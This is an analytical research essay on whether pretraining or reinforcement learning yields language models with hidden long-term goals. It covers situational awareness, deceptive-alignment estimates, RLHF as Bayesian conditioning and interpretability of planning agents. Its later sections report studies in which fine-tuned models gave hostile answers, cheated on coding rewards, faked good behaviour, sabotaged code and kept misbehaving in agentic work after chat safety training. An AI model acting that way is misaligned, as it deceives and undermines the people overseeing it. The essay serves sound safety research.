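A learned optimizer inside a base model could in principle want something outside the text, such as more paperclips, and still predict well enough to survive pretraining. Unless it was mistaken about how its predictions affect the world, it would need a goal that extends beyond the end of training, a reason to think that accurate predictions help that goal, and situational awareness, which means knowing that it is a model and how developers train and use it. Next-token loss rewards situational awareness a little, but it doesn't reward the goal, because it rewards accurate predictions whatever the reason for them. Pretraining is therefore unlikely to produce such optimizers, though it still could in a few ways.

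### A goal that outlasts training

Pretraining doesn't directly reward a model for caring about anything beyond the current passage, so gradient descent would have to add a long-term goal as an extra step. Some sceptics argue that it couldn't do this gradually. Suppose a model's concern for its goal halves with every h tokens of training, and N tokens of training remain. The share of its concern that falls after training is

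$$2^{-N/h}$$

With a trillion tokens left and an h of one million, this share is 2^(−1,000,000). Doubling h raises it to 2^(−500,000), which is still effectively zero. A slightly longer-term goal therefore gives the model practically no more reason to cooperate with training, so it doesn't produce the small improvements that gradient descent relies on.

This is a good argument against a long-term goal growing gradually out of a short-term one, but a goal needn't start out short-term. "More paperclips" contains no time limit, and adding one makes the goal longer to describe. The trade-off also matters less in pretraining than in a game. The agent on the 3-by-3 grid gave up two visits to corner B by playing along. A base model's outputs go only to the loss calculation, so a model with the paperclip goal gives up no paperclips by predicting accurately. Even a tiny concern for what happens after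 training would then favour accurate prediction. However, none of this explains why gradient descent would produce the goal.

### What pretraining teaches a model about itself

Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own situation, can help it predict some text. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues suggest that a model could predict better if it understood how people selected its training data. It could also examine its own structure to predict what other AIs write or what machine-learning papers report, and recognize its own outputs if any appeared in the training text. They think these gains are small compared with those in reinforcement learning, where a model acts directly in the world, so a predictor might go without situational awareness for much longer than a model trained that way. They still expect it to become worth learning eventually.

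Jacob Pfau, commenting on their essay, expects the gains from situational awareness to increase as developers clean their data more thoroughly, for example by removing duplicate documents. A model that recognizes the opening of an article it has already trained on, and knows that developers delete exact copies, should expect the text to depart from the article at some point. Hubinger replied that situational awareness matters in pretraining, but less than in most other kinds of training.

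A model can also learn a lot about language models without applying any of it to itself. It can complete a textbook's explanation of next-token loss the same way it would complete one of photosynthesis. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues add that a model can even predict how a person who understood the model's situation would respond to it, without being situationally aware itself.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looks for signs of self-knowledge in language models, including base models. It tests whether linear probes can tell 200 evaluation prompts from 200 prompts that real users sent to chatbots. Each probe's score is how often it ranks a random evaluation prompt above a random ordinary one, which would be 0.5 by chance. Every model had a layer where the score was above 0.7. Probes could already separate the two kinds of prompt in the base versions of two Olmo 3 models,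 and the separation improved considerably after the first stage of fine-tuning.

This result concerns the model's own hidden states, not a character. But benchmark questions and chat messages differ in style, and a model has to represent such differences to predict either kind of text. A probe that separates the two therefore doesn't show that the model has a belief about its own situation.

The other study, *From Simulation to Enaction* by Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), tested whether models react differently to text they wrote. It measured the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities, which is zero when the model is certain and higher when it spreads its probability over many tokens. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B had much lower entropy when it read its own answers than when it read other models' answers to the same 20 prompts. The base version had nearly the same entropy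 for all the answers.

That comparison is imperfect because the tuned model wrote the text, so it wasn't strictly the base model's own. A test on OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model, avoids this problem by having each version read text it had generated itself. The base version showed essentially no effect.

Base models become more certain as they generate text at low temperature. Asvin G. and Lindsey attribute this to unsurprising tokens accumulating in the context. A model can react to how predictable a text has been without knowing who wrote it, which might explain some of the informal reports that base models notice when they are generating. Their results are evidence that the base models they tested don't themselves recognize their own text, as opposed to any character they simulate. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model could recognize its own writing without becoming more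 certain.

### A reason to predict well

A base model that had a long-term goal and knew it was in training might predict accurately to protect that goal, but in pretraining accurate predictions protect it only partly. Gradient descent changes the parameters after every batch, even when the model predicts as well as it can, because ordinary text always leaves some loss. Parameters that store a goal without helping prediction can drift, or shrink under weight decay. The goal would be fairly safe only if the model's accuracy depended on it, for example because the model chose each prediction by working out what would serve the goal. Even then, fine-tuning, which usually follows pretraining, could change the goal.

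Sceptics also argue that situational awareness and long-term goals are useless without each other, so gradient descent has no reason to develop either. A simple formula shows what this argument assumes. Let s be the amount of situational awareness and h the length of the goal's time horizon:

$$L(s,h) = L_0 - a s + b h - c\,s h \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = b - c s$$

Here a is how much awareness lowers the loss on its own, b is how much a longer-term goal raises it on its own, and c is the additional reduction from having both. If a is zero, adding a little of either property to a model that has neither does not lower the loss. But the uses listed above suggest that a is small and positive, so awareness would grow by itself. Once s exceeded b/c, a longer-term goal would start to lower the loss.

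The better reply is that c should be close to zero in pretraining. As with the overhang, next-token loss already makes the model use its best prediction, so scheming should add little.

### How a goal might get in anyway

One way a predictor could come to care about outcomes in the world is if gradient descent repurposes the planning machinery the model needs to predict people, so that the model schemes for its own goals. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues fear this.

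Pretraining makes it harder to repurpose the planner to pursue a fixed goal. The planner has to work for whichever character the text describes, such as White on one chess move and Black on the next, so giving it a fixed goal would make the model's predictions worse. Gradient descent would have to keep the planner as it is and add a second use for it, which wouldn't lower the loss. Replacing the goal becomes easier if further training narrows the model to a single role.

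A predictor might also search over programs to solve a hard part of a prediction and find a program with goals, even if the predictor has none itself. Unlike a well-intentioned agent, a pure predictor has no reason to avoid running a dangerous program just because the result would be bad. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues suggest having the model audit its own searches, if it becomes able to audit them before it becomes able to run them. Alternatively, developers could rely on long written reasoning, so that no single pass through the network is powerful enough to search over programs. The small circuits that researchers have found in predictors don't search over programs.

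The third route starts with a model whose only goal is accuracy. The model may have to manage its limited computing effort. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues worry that it might treat the rest of the world as another "internal cognitive resource" and start rearranging the world to improve its predictions. It would then care about data centres and electricity because they help it predict.

During pretraining, nothing outside the network can help with a prediction, so next-token loss neither rewards nor penalises seeking outside computing power. A model that counts only its own layers as computing power therefore behaves the same on the training text as one that would count every computer on Earth. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues doubt that behavioural tests could distinguish the two without misleading the model about its situation. They hope that the right boundary between a model and the world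 is the more natural one to learn, or that researchers will be able to look inside a model and check which boundary it learned.

The worry seems remote for current base models, because a network that allocates computation through attention and learned habits doesn't need a general concept of a resource that could expand to include data centres. The worry applies to a predictor that explicitly searches for ways to get more computation.

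### Goal agnosticism

The pseudonymous writer porby argues in *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* that training on broad enough text removes a model's own preferences about the world. Porby calls a system goal agnostic if nobody can accurately describe it as having unconditional preferences about the world outside it, and if a random sample of its behaviour is very unlikely to turn up a dangerous optimizer. Such a system's preferences concern only which output should follow which input.

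The second requirement is needed because a dangerous machine can easily meet the first. porby imagines a machine with a switch that does nothing in one position and tries to cause as much harm as possible in the other. The machine as a whole has no unconditional preference, but it is obviously dangerous. A language model is more like a machine whose switch has an enormous number of positions, nearly all of them harmless.

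The argument for why training produces such systems uses chess and antichess, a variant in which players try to lose their pieces. Suppose the training records contain equal numbers of both games, and in a certain kind of position players give away their queen 1% of the time in chess and 60% of the time in antichess. A model that tells the games apart can reach an average loss of about 0.36 nats. A model that assigns this move the same probability in both games can't do better than about 0.61. Whenever a preference from one game affects predictions in the other, the predictions get worse and training corrects the error. As the training data expands to include more games, ordinary writing, computer programs and scientific data, fewer and fewer preferences suit all of it.

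The argument depends on the breadth of the data. Porby concedes that a model trained to predict one particular person under all conditions wouldn't be goal agnostic, because the person has preferences about the world.

This is a convincing argument against preferences that affect predictions. It is less useful against a goal that the model hides, because a hidden goal makes no difference to the loss. porby replies that any such goal would have had to emerge while the model was still too weak to hide it, when training would have removed it. The *FAQ* describes one way around this:

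1. Training produces a general-purpose optimizer that many predictions share and that is trivially easy to point at a new target.
2. The optimizer becomes capable enough to understand that it is in training.
3. Its target changes from "predict this" to "do something else, but predict this for now", too quickly for gradient descent to reverse the change.

porby doubts that training tends towards such an optimizer, that the change could happen quickly enough, and that the new version would predict as well with a more complicated job to do. The doubt about speed matters least. If the new version predicted equally well, gradient descent wouldn't push back however slowly the change happened, so the argument depends on whether the extra work costs accuracy. Earlier estimates of that cost were very small.

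The design of the network matters too. porby imagines a predictor that passes each input to a simulated world of conscious beings, where a hero spends years searching for the right next token. Such a system could be trained on the same loss, but it would have plenty of room for beings with other goals. A transformer has far less room for them between input and output. This is a reason to expect goal agnosticism from today's designs, but not from next-token loss in general.

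porby also distinguishes being a good predictor from wanting to predict well. A model that wants to do inference might try to do as much of it as possible, and in the extreme case this "eats the universe". The *FAQ* argues that next-token loss penalizes such wanting, since biasing early predictions to help later ones raises the loss. But as with the diary of coffee and tea, the loss penalizes the bias, not the desire.

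Even a system with no goals could cause a disaster. A commenter on the *FAQ* imagines one that is extremely good at inventing nanotechnology but only moderately good at checking the consequences. In this scenario, the system could have thought harder about them, but it had no goal that would make it do so. porby agrees that this could happen and classes it as accidental misuse by people.

### When the model predicts an AI

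A base model can also write about an AI with ambitions of its own. Those ambitions belong to a simulated character and depend on the descriptions of AIs in the training text.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different mixtures of text. They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as designing a successor that would secretly preserve the AI's own values. The added documents in the table below made up about 1% of the training text and covered scenarios similar to those in only one of the two sets of questions.

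| Training text | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% isn't evidence of a strong drive for power. The drop to 9% means that the model's expectations of how an "AI assistant" will behave are easy to change. Tice and colleagues designed the questions to measure those expectations without requiring advanced capabilities, so their results don't measure whether a base model reasons strategically about its own training.

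Anthropic's *Assistant axis* also concerns a character, the helpful assistant, and describes a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to it. The direction looked very similar in base models and their further-trained versions. In the base models, it was already associated with therapists, consultants and coaches, which suggests that the assistant inherits some traits from human roles in the training text.

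A predictor might portray a scheming AI without anyone asking it to. If both players in a chess record are rated above 3,000, they are almost certainly computer programs, so a good predictor should expect a program's moves. Similarly, a model that reads exceptionally good scientific work might infer that an AI wrote it, then continue it as it expects a powerful AI would. If it expects powerful AIs to be deceptive, its output could be deceptive even though the model has no goal of its own. The output could be as dangerous to a reader as if the model had such a goal, but the remedy would be different, because changing what the model expects of AIs should help.

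### What the stated probabilities cover

Estimates of how likely pretraining is to produce a deceptive model range from under 1% to 30%, but they often refer to different events. Several appear in *Deceptive alignment and homuncularity*, a written dialogue from the end of 2023 published about a year later, and in the comments on it. In the comments, Hubinger first put the chance that pretraining or light further training would produce a coherent deceptive agent at about 1%. Another commenter pointed out that he had said 30% two years earlier for what looked like a similar situation.

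Hubinger replied that the 30% included cases where further training breaks the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, the claim that a model is still a predictor after reinforcement learning from human feedback. He thought his 2023 work with Jermyn had already made his view of pretraining clear. The commenter disagreed, because that work gives reasons for optimism but doesn't suggest a figure as low as 1%. Hubinger then cited a talk in which he had said 5–10%, agreed that 1% was probably too low and changed his comment to 5%.

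| Estimate | Whose | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 30% | Hubinger, two years before the comments | Deceptively aligned language models, if GPT-style models are the first path to transformative AI; includes further training |
| About 1%, changed to 5% | Hubinger, in the comments | A coherent deceptive agent after pretraining or light further training |
| 1–5% | Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* | A coherent misaligned model from pretraining alone |
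| Perhaps 5% | The other commenter | Deception arising in pretraining, if pretraining alone produced AI that could replace all human experts |
| Under 1% | Sceptics who make the arguments about small steps | Deceptive alignment in transformative AI, including after fine-tuning |

The other commenter's 5% depends on the unusual condition that pretraining alone produces a model that capable. Such a model would probably be doing a great deal of reasoning that nobody could read, and something surprising would already have happened. This commenter also thought that the prediction goal's short description mattered little, and that low situational awareness and short-sighted training were better reasons for optimism. This view fits with how hard it is to measure a goal's length in bits.

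The participants also disagreed about whether anyone had predicted trouble from pretraining alone. Alex Turner, one of the two people in the dialogue, claimed credit because pretrained models still hadn't shown consistent goals across contexts. Someone he had criticized answered that almost nobody had expected them to, and that the worry was about future systems with far more reinforcement learning. Someone else quoted Scott Alexander's concern that an AI might absorb a moral system in pretraining and then resist a better one. Someone replied that the moral system could shape how the model acts when prompted to be an agent, without the model having a constant underlying goal. Turner's observation, like Hubinger's point about scaling, is evidence only against goals that a model hides badly.

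The sceptics' figure of under 1% covers fine-tuning as well as pretraining. That makes it harder to defend than the same figure for pretraining alone, because a model's outputs during fine-tuning can affect its later rewards.

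## Do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning redirect the model's internal search?

During pretraining, a model's predictions have no effect on the text that follows them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself, so its earlier outputs affect what comes later, and training favours outputs that lead to a high score for the finished answer or task. This might only change which text the model predicts, or it might also redirect the planning machinery that the model uses to predict people towards a goal of the model's own.

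### Credit for a whole task

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which of two texts a person would prefer. They then fine-tune the language model to write texts that the reward model scores highly. For some tasks a program can give the score instead, for example by running tests on code.

If a model π writes a text x of T tokens and receives the reward r(x), the expected reward has the gradient

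$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(x)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) \Big]$$

The reward for the whole text multiplies the term for every token, so an early word gets credit for what comes long after it.

Suppose an assistant begins half its answers with "Yes" and half with "No", and people approve of 80% of the first kind and 40% of the second. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the score for "Yes" is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.1. Training on this reward makes "Yes" more common until nearly every answer begins with it. Next-token training on a fixed set of answers, half of which began with "Yes", would have kept the probability of "Yes" at 0.5 however much people liked the rest of the answer.

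A coding episode might take a hundred steps and be scored only at the end. A model would do well by choosing each step for its effect on the final score, or by predicting what a competent programmer would do next. Training on results therefore rewards planning, but the plan could still belong to a character the model is simulating.

### Reinforcement learning as Bayesian updating

Maximizing reward without any constraint degrades a language model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the highest expected reward goes to a model that puts all its probability on the single best-scoring text. That model would write the same thing every time, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Researchers have seen milder versions of this collapse, with repetitive and less fluent text, in translation, summarization,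 story generation and code.

The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model π₀:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, averaged over texts that the new model writes. The number β sets how much extra reward the model needs to justify a given departure. The best possible model under this objective is

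$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big)$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*.

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the weight of the evidence. Suppose a pretrained model would give one of three answers to a question. The last three columns show each answer's probability after training, at three values of β.

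| Answer | Before training | Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.70 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.0006 |
| Rude | 0.25 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 | almost 0 |
| Careful | 0.05 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.9994 |

With β = 1, the careful answer's higher reward multiplies its odds against the plain answer by e, from 1:14 to about 1:5. The plain answer is still the most likely because it was so much more likely to begin with. With β = 0.1, the reward outweighs the prior, and the model almost always gives the careful answer.

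The resemblance to conditioning is exact when the reward is a rule. To get a chatbot that never swears, developers can give every text with a swear word a weight of 0 and every other text a weight of 1. If 10% of the pretrained model's texts contain swearing, each remaining text becomes about 1.11 times as likely, and the odds between any two of them stay the same. Discarding every sample with a swear word and drawing again would give the same distribution.

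The result also holds when a reward is given for a whole task. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it for trajectories, the complete sequences of states that an agent passes through. A single reward r after a hundred steps multiplies the old probability of the entire attempt by exp(r/β).

### What the formula leaves open

The formula describes what the trained model writes, but it doesn't determine how the network works. One network might predict what a careful person would write. Another might want reward and treat every departure from π₀ as a cost. Both could produce the probabilities in the table. Korbak and colleagues note that one can rewrite the penalized objective as an ordinary expected reward:

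$$r'(x) = r(x) + \beta\big(\log \pi_0(x) - \log \pi(x)\big)$$

"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" argues for the Bayesian description because maximizing reward without the KL penalty degrades a model, while some methods that only move a model towards a target distribution work well and aren't equivalent to reinforcement learning. This is a good reason to think of the training method as inference, but much weaker evidence about whether the trained network contains an optimizer with its own objective.

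Real training also departs from the ideal. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues report that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model reaches a set KL divergence from its starting point. In one set of experiments, the penalty increased the reward model's score at a given divergence but not the true reward. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account doesn't explain why reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, which means that doubling the gain in reward takes about four times the divergence.

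A model that has only been conditioned on a flawed reward can look as if it is scheming for a high score. Suppose the pretrained model in the table would also write a garbled text with a probability of one in a million, and a flaw in the reward model gives this text a reward of 10. With β = 1, the garbled text ends up with about 1% of the probability. With β = 0.5, it gets 98%. The same formula applies to the garbled text and the polite answers, so nothing inside the model has to look for flaws. Reward models do have flaws of this kind, and they are trained to fit the judgements of people who, in two RLHF studies, agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time. Evidence that a model exploits its reward is therefore not enough to refute the view that it is still a predictor.

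### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis and its rival

According to the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, a model trained with human feedback is still a predictor, but it now predicts under a particular condition, such as that a helpful person is writing the reply. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues consider this plausible but uncertain. If it is true, developers can pick a condition they think is safe and reward the model for meeting it, much like writing a very good prompt. If training has instead produced an agent, developers have no reason to expect that a different condition would stop it from pursuing its objective.

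According to the rival account, training keeps the planner and drops most of the prediction around it. At first the model earns reward by predicting a very helpful person, including how that person talks and what they would overlook. But the reward depends mainly on whether the person's plan solves the user's problem, so gradient descent can remove most of the prediction of the person and connect the planner directly to the output.

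The earlier example of the weak chess player shows how small a change this might take. The pretrained model gave the player's best move a probability of 0.3, and it may have used an internal search to find that move. Suppose developers reward the best move with 1 and all others with 0, and β is 0.25. The formula raises the best move's probability to 0.96. Training could reach that probability by making the model expect a strong player, or by letting the search control the output. In the second case, the parts that modelled beginners would no longer be used and might decay.

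This version of the rival account assumes high path dependence, where the final model depends on what training built first. If path dependence is low, the danger comes from the length of the condition. A prompt supplies the condition as input, but fine-tuning has to store it in the weights. In the invented figures used earlier, the prediction goal took 42 bits and the simplest other long-term goal took 40. If describing the right kind of helpful person takes another 100 bits, the predictor needs 142. An agent with the simple goal still needs only 40, because it works out what earns reward each time it runs. A simplicity prior would then favour the agent by 2¹⁰² to 1.

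The objections to counting bits apply here too, but the argument is stronger than for pretraining, where the two goals were about equally short.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues think the conditioning hypothesis is much more likely to hold if path dependence is high. The main support for the hypothesis is that training starts from a predictor, and the starting point matters less if every run ends up in the same place. They suggest preserving the predictor by mixing ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning or by using a KL penalty.

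Training on batches of ordinary text during fine-tuning looks safer than using a KL penalty. The penalty compares the fine-tuned model with the original only on texts that the fine-tuned model writes in response to the fine-tuning prompts. If none of those prompts involved predicting beginners' chess, the model could lose that ability without increasing the penalty. Batches of ordinary text would keep testing it.

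Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue for something close to the rival account. They say that a model plans towards internally represented goals if it meets three conditions:

1. It represents outcomes that its behaviour could influence.
2. It has an internal forecast of what each plan would bring about.
3. It reliably draws on both when it acts, in order to bring about certain outcomes that it favours.

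They expect reinforcement learning on a wide range of computer tasks to produce such models, because planning is an efficient way to do long tasks and developers will choose designs that allow it. They leave open whether next-token training alone could do the same.

A good base model probably meets the first two conditions, at least in part, because it has to predict people who plan. It fails the third because the favoured outcomes change with the character it is predicting. Reinforcement learning that rewards similar outcomes on every task pushes a model towards meeting the third. But a predictor that always plays one character with steady goals would also meet all three, so the definition doesn't distinguish between the two accounts.

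A predictor and an agent differ when the text calls for a different character. If a prompt contains the record of a beginner's game, a predictor should start giving blunders a high probability again. An agent would keep its own goal, though it might imitate the beginner if that served the goal.

### Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search

If a model contains a general search that accepts different targets, gradient descent might easily redirect it, and people might be able to as well. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) proposes finding the model's search process and its internal concept for what developers want, then rewiring the search to aim at that concept. He calls this "Just Retarget the Search".

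The proposal assumes that the model has a usable concept for the target, such as what the user intends, and that it has developed a general-purpose search whose target developers can replace. If both hold, developers can set the inner objective directly instead of hoping that training produces the right one, but they still have to choose the right target. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects that developers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, starting when it is only partly formed.

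The replies to his post focus on the second assumption. One critic argued that search takes more computation than heuristics. A model that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might consider ten plans, or a million, and pick the best, but most of the work would be generating those plans, and changing how the model chose among them wouldn't change which plans it came up with.

A defender answered that a search can generate its own heuristics. For example, it can estimate how far a point in a maze is from the exit by ignoring the walls and measuring the straight-line distance. This works for any exit in the same maze, so the heuristic depends on the environment and not on the goal.

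Another commenter replied with the example of Stockfish, a chess engine whose heuristics are specialized for winning. Someone could change its target to having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, but would have to throw away those heuristics and its endgame tables. On this view, a retargeted search would work but would be much weaker than one built for its goal.

People are the best example on the defender's side, since the same person can find housing for thirteen people at two days' notice and then write moderation rules for a website. But the discussion also brought out an ambiguity, because a general search that another part of the network calls with a new subproblem each time has no permanent objective. To retarget the whole system, one would have to change only the outermost call and leave the search free to set its own subgoals.

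A general planner is more plausible in a language model than in a chess engine, because predicting many kinds of people is easier with a planner that can pursue any of their goals. Training on a single task instead favors heuristics specialized for that task, which save computation. So if pretraining does build a general planner, reinforcement learning might redirect it at first and then make it harder to redirect again.

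### Tests in networks that play games

Researchers have looked for targets and searches inside small networks, where they know the rules and can check the answers.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. In new mazes, where the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. A simple formula based on three distances predicted its destination with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was nearby, even after the researchers accounted for path length.

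Halfway through the network, the activity of 11 of the 128 channels marks the position of the cheese. Replacing this activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the network's preferred move at the point where the two routes separate in 40% of cases. The preferred move changed in only 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

Setting one of the 32,768 activations at this layer to a high value often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the cheese itself worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

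These edits show that a target can be replaced, at least in part, but they aren't evidence of search. They seem to act like a false report of where the cheese is, and a network that followed simple rules for moving towards cheese would respond in much the same way.

The evidence for looking ahead is stronger in chess. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined the part of the engine Leela Chess Zero that proposes moves in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The full engine also runs an external search, but they removed it and tested a single pass through the network. They chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version didn't, so that simple rules were less likely to be enough to solve them.

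Leela is a chess-playing transformer that treats each of the 64 squares like a token. Jenner and colleagues disturbed the information stored on one square at a time by copying in activity from a slightly altered position. The effect was unusually large for the square where the player's move after next would land. Disturbing that square's information in the tenth layer typically cut the odds of the right move by the same factor as a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. A probe could also predict that later move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a copy with random parameters.

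They didn't test whether Leela compares several lines of play, which they would require before calling the process search. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports evidence that Leela considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead.

Leela is a useful comparison for a language model because it learned by predicting the moves chosen by an external search, with the same type of loss as next-token prediction. An earlier version of the network had guided that search. Leela therefore supports the idea that a model trained to predict planners can learn to look ahead. It is less useful for showing that the target of a learned search can be replaced, because none of these experiments gave Leela a goal other than good chess.

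The look-ahead also doesn't always control the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move Leela would have chosen at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move appeared in a middle layer but not in the final answer. Of these, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. The look-ahead was working normally, but the late layers favoured safe play and overrode it. When the researchers pushed the network's activity away from safety, it recovered the solution in 71.7% of the puzzles.

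This is the arrangement described earlier, in which a search supplies one input and the rest of the network determines how much weight it gets. Fine-tuning might redirect such a network by changing the weight on the search's answer and leaving the search alone. But Sandmann and colleagues show that Leela's overrides were not accurate predictions of a cautious player. They were mistakes by the standard of its own training target, which put almost all the probability on the solution.

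The clearest case of planning comes from a network trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban. In this puzzle, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid and can easily get a box stuck. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read from the network, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Together these directions form a plan of the route. The agent extends its plan forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and appears to drop routes that turn out to be blocked. The plan improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before moving.

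They then edited the plan. In one set of 200 levels, the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and it normally took the short one. After the edits, it took the long path and still solved the level in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer. In another 200 levels, edits to a box's route succeeded in 56–81% of cases. Edits of similar size in random directions succeeded in 4–34% of cases.

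So the agent's plans cause its behaviour, and researchers can edit them. The edits changed the agent's route but not its goal. In every successful case, it still put the boxes on the targets, as it had in training. A search can therefore be real and still have its goal built into how it works, much as squared error is built into the least-squares circuits.

The most direct test of Wentworth's premise had a negative result. *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) describes an attempt to find and replace the goals of a small agent in an open-ended environment. The agent had reflexes tied to particular goals, which some edits could partly redirect. But *Searching for Goals*, an account of the same project, reports no retargetable long-range reasoning. One small agent can't rule out such reasoning in larger models, and an agent that can't plan far ahead is a poor place to look for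 it.

### Fine-tuned language models

No one appears to have found a general search in a large language model and compared its target before and after fine-tuning. Hanna and Ameisen found planning circuits in Qwen-3, but these handled specific cases, such as choosing "an" before "accountant". The evidence on language models is so far about behaviour and individual features.

The best-known result is emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the time on eight selected questions. The same code didn't have this effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

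That control favours the conditioning explanation. Suppose a model initially assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the assistant being malicious, and that a malicious assistant hides a flaw in half its programs while an ordinary one leaves a flaw in 1%. Each flawed program multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so three of them raise the odds to about 125 to 1. If the user asked for the flaw, both kinds of assistant would supply it, so the odds don't change.

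Exact Bayesian updating can't be the whole explanation, though. After 6,000 examples, it should have put nearly all the probability on a malicious assistant, and the model should have acted like one more often than one time in five. The model may have learned a mixture of several characters, or a habit that applies mainly to code and only partly carries over to other tasks.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model and identified features that became more active after this kind of fine-tuning. The most important one responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned model reduced them. Fine-tuning the misaligned model further on a few hundred harmless examples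 largely restored its good behaviour.

This is the most direct evidence for conditioning, because fine-tuning strengthened a representation that the model apparently already used to predict characters. It fits *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks et al.), in which further training selects and refines a character that the pretrained model could already play. It also fits Anthropic's finding that the direction for the helpful assistant exists in base models. But a feature that controls which character appears isn't a search process, and these experiments could miss a planner with its own target elsewhere in the network.

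Reinforcement learning on real tasks is a harder test, because it rewards the model for results. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic uses for its own models. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals, fake good behaviour and attempt to sabotage code, none of which the training had rewarded. Safety training on chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but the misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent.

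Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the sabotage and the faking. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer spread to other kinds of misbehaviour. A new objective would explain the sabotage and faking seen without this instruction. But if training had simply built a planner that pursues high scores, the wording of the prompt should have mattered less, since the rewarded actions were the same. The result makes more sense if the model learns what sort of character would cheat in the circumstances described.

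The persistence of misbehaviour in agentic work is more ambiguous. It could mean that chat training changed the model's expectations only for chats, or that a goal survived the training and the model hid it where people were checking. Distinguishing these explanations would take a larger version of the test with the beginner's chess game, in which researchers place the model in many unrelated roles and see whether the same aim keeps appearing in roles that don't call for it.

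Some changes after pretraining don't look like conditioning on a character. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a tuned Llama model reacted differently to its own text than to other text, while its base version did not. An optimizer that planned around its own future outputs would need that sensitivity. But the tuned model might also react differently just because its own narrow style is easy for it to predict.

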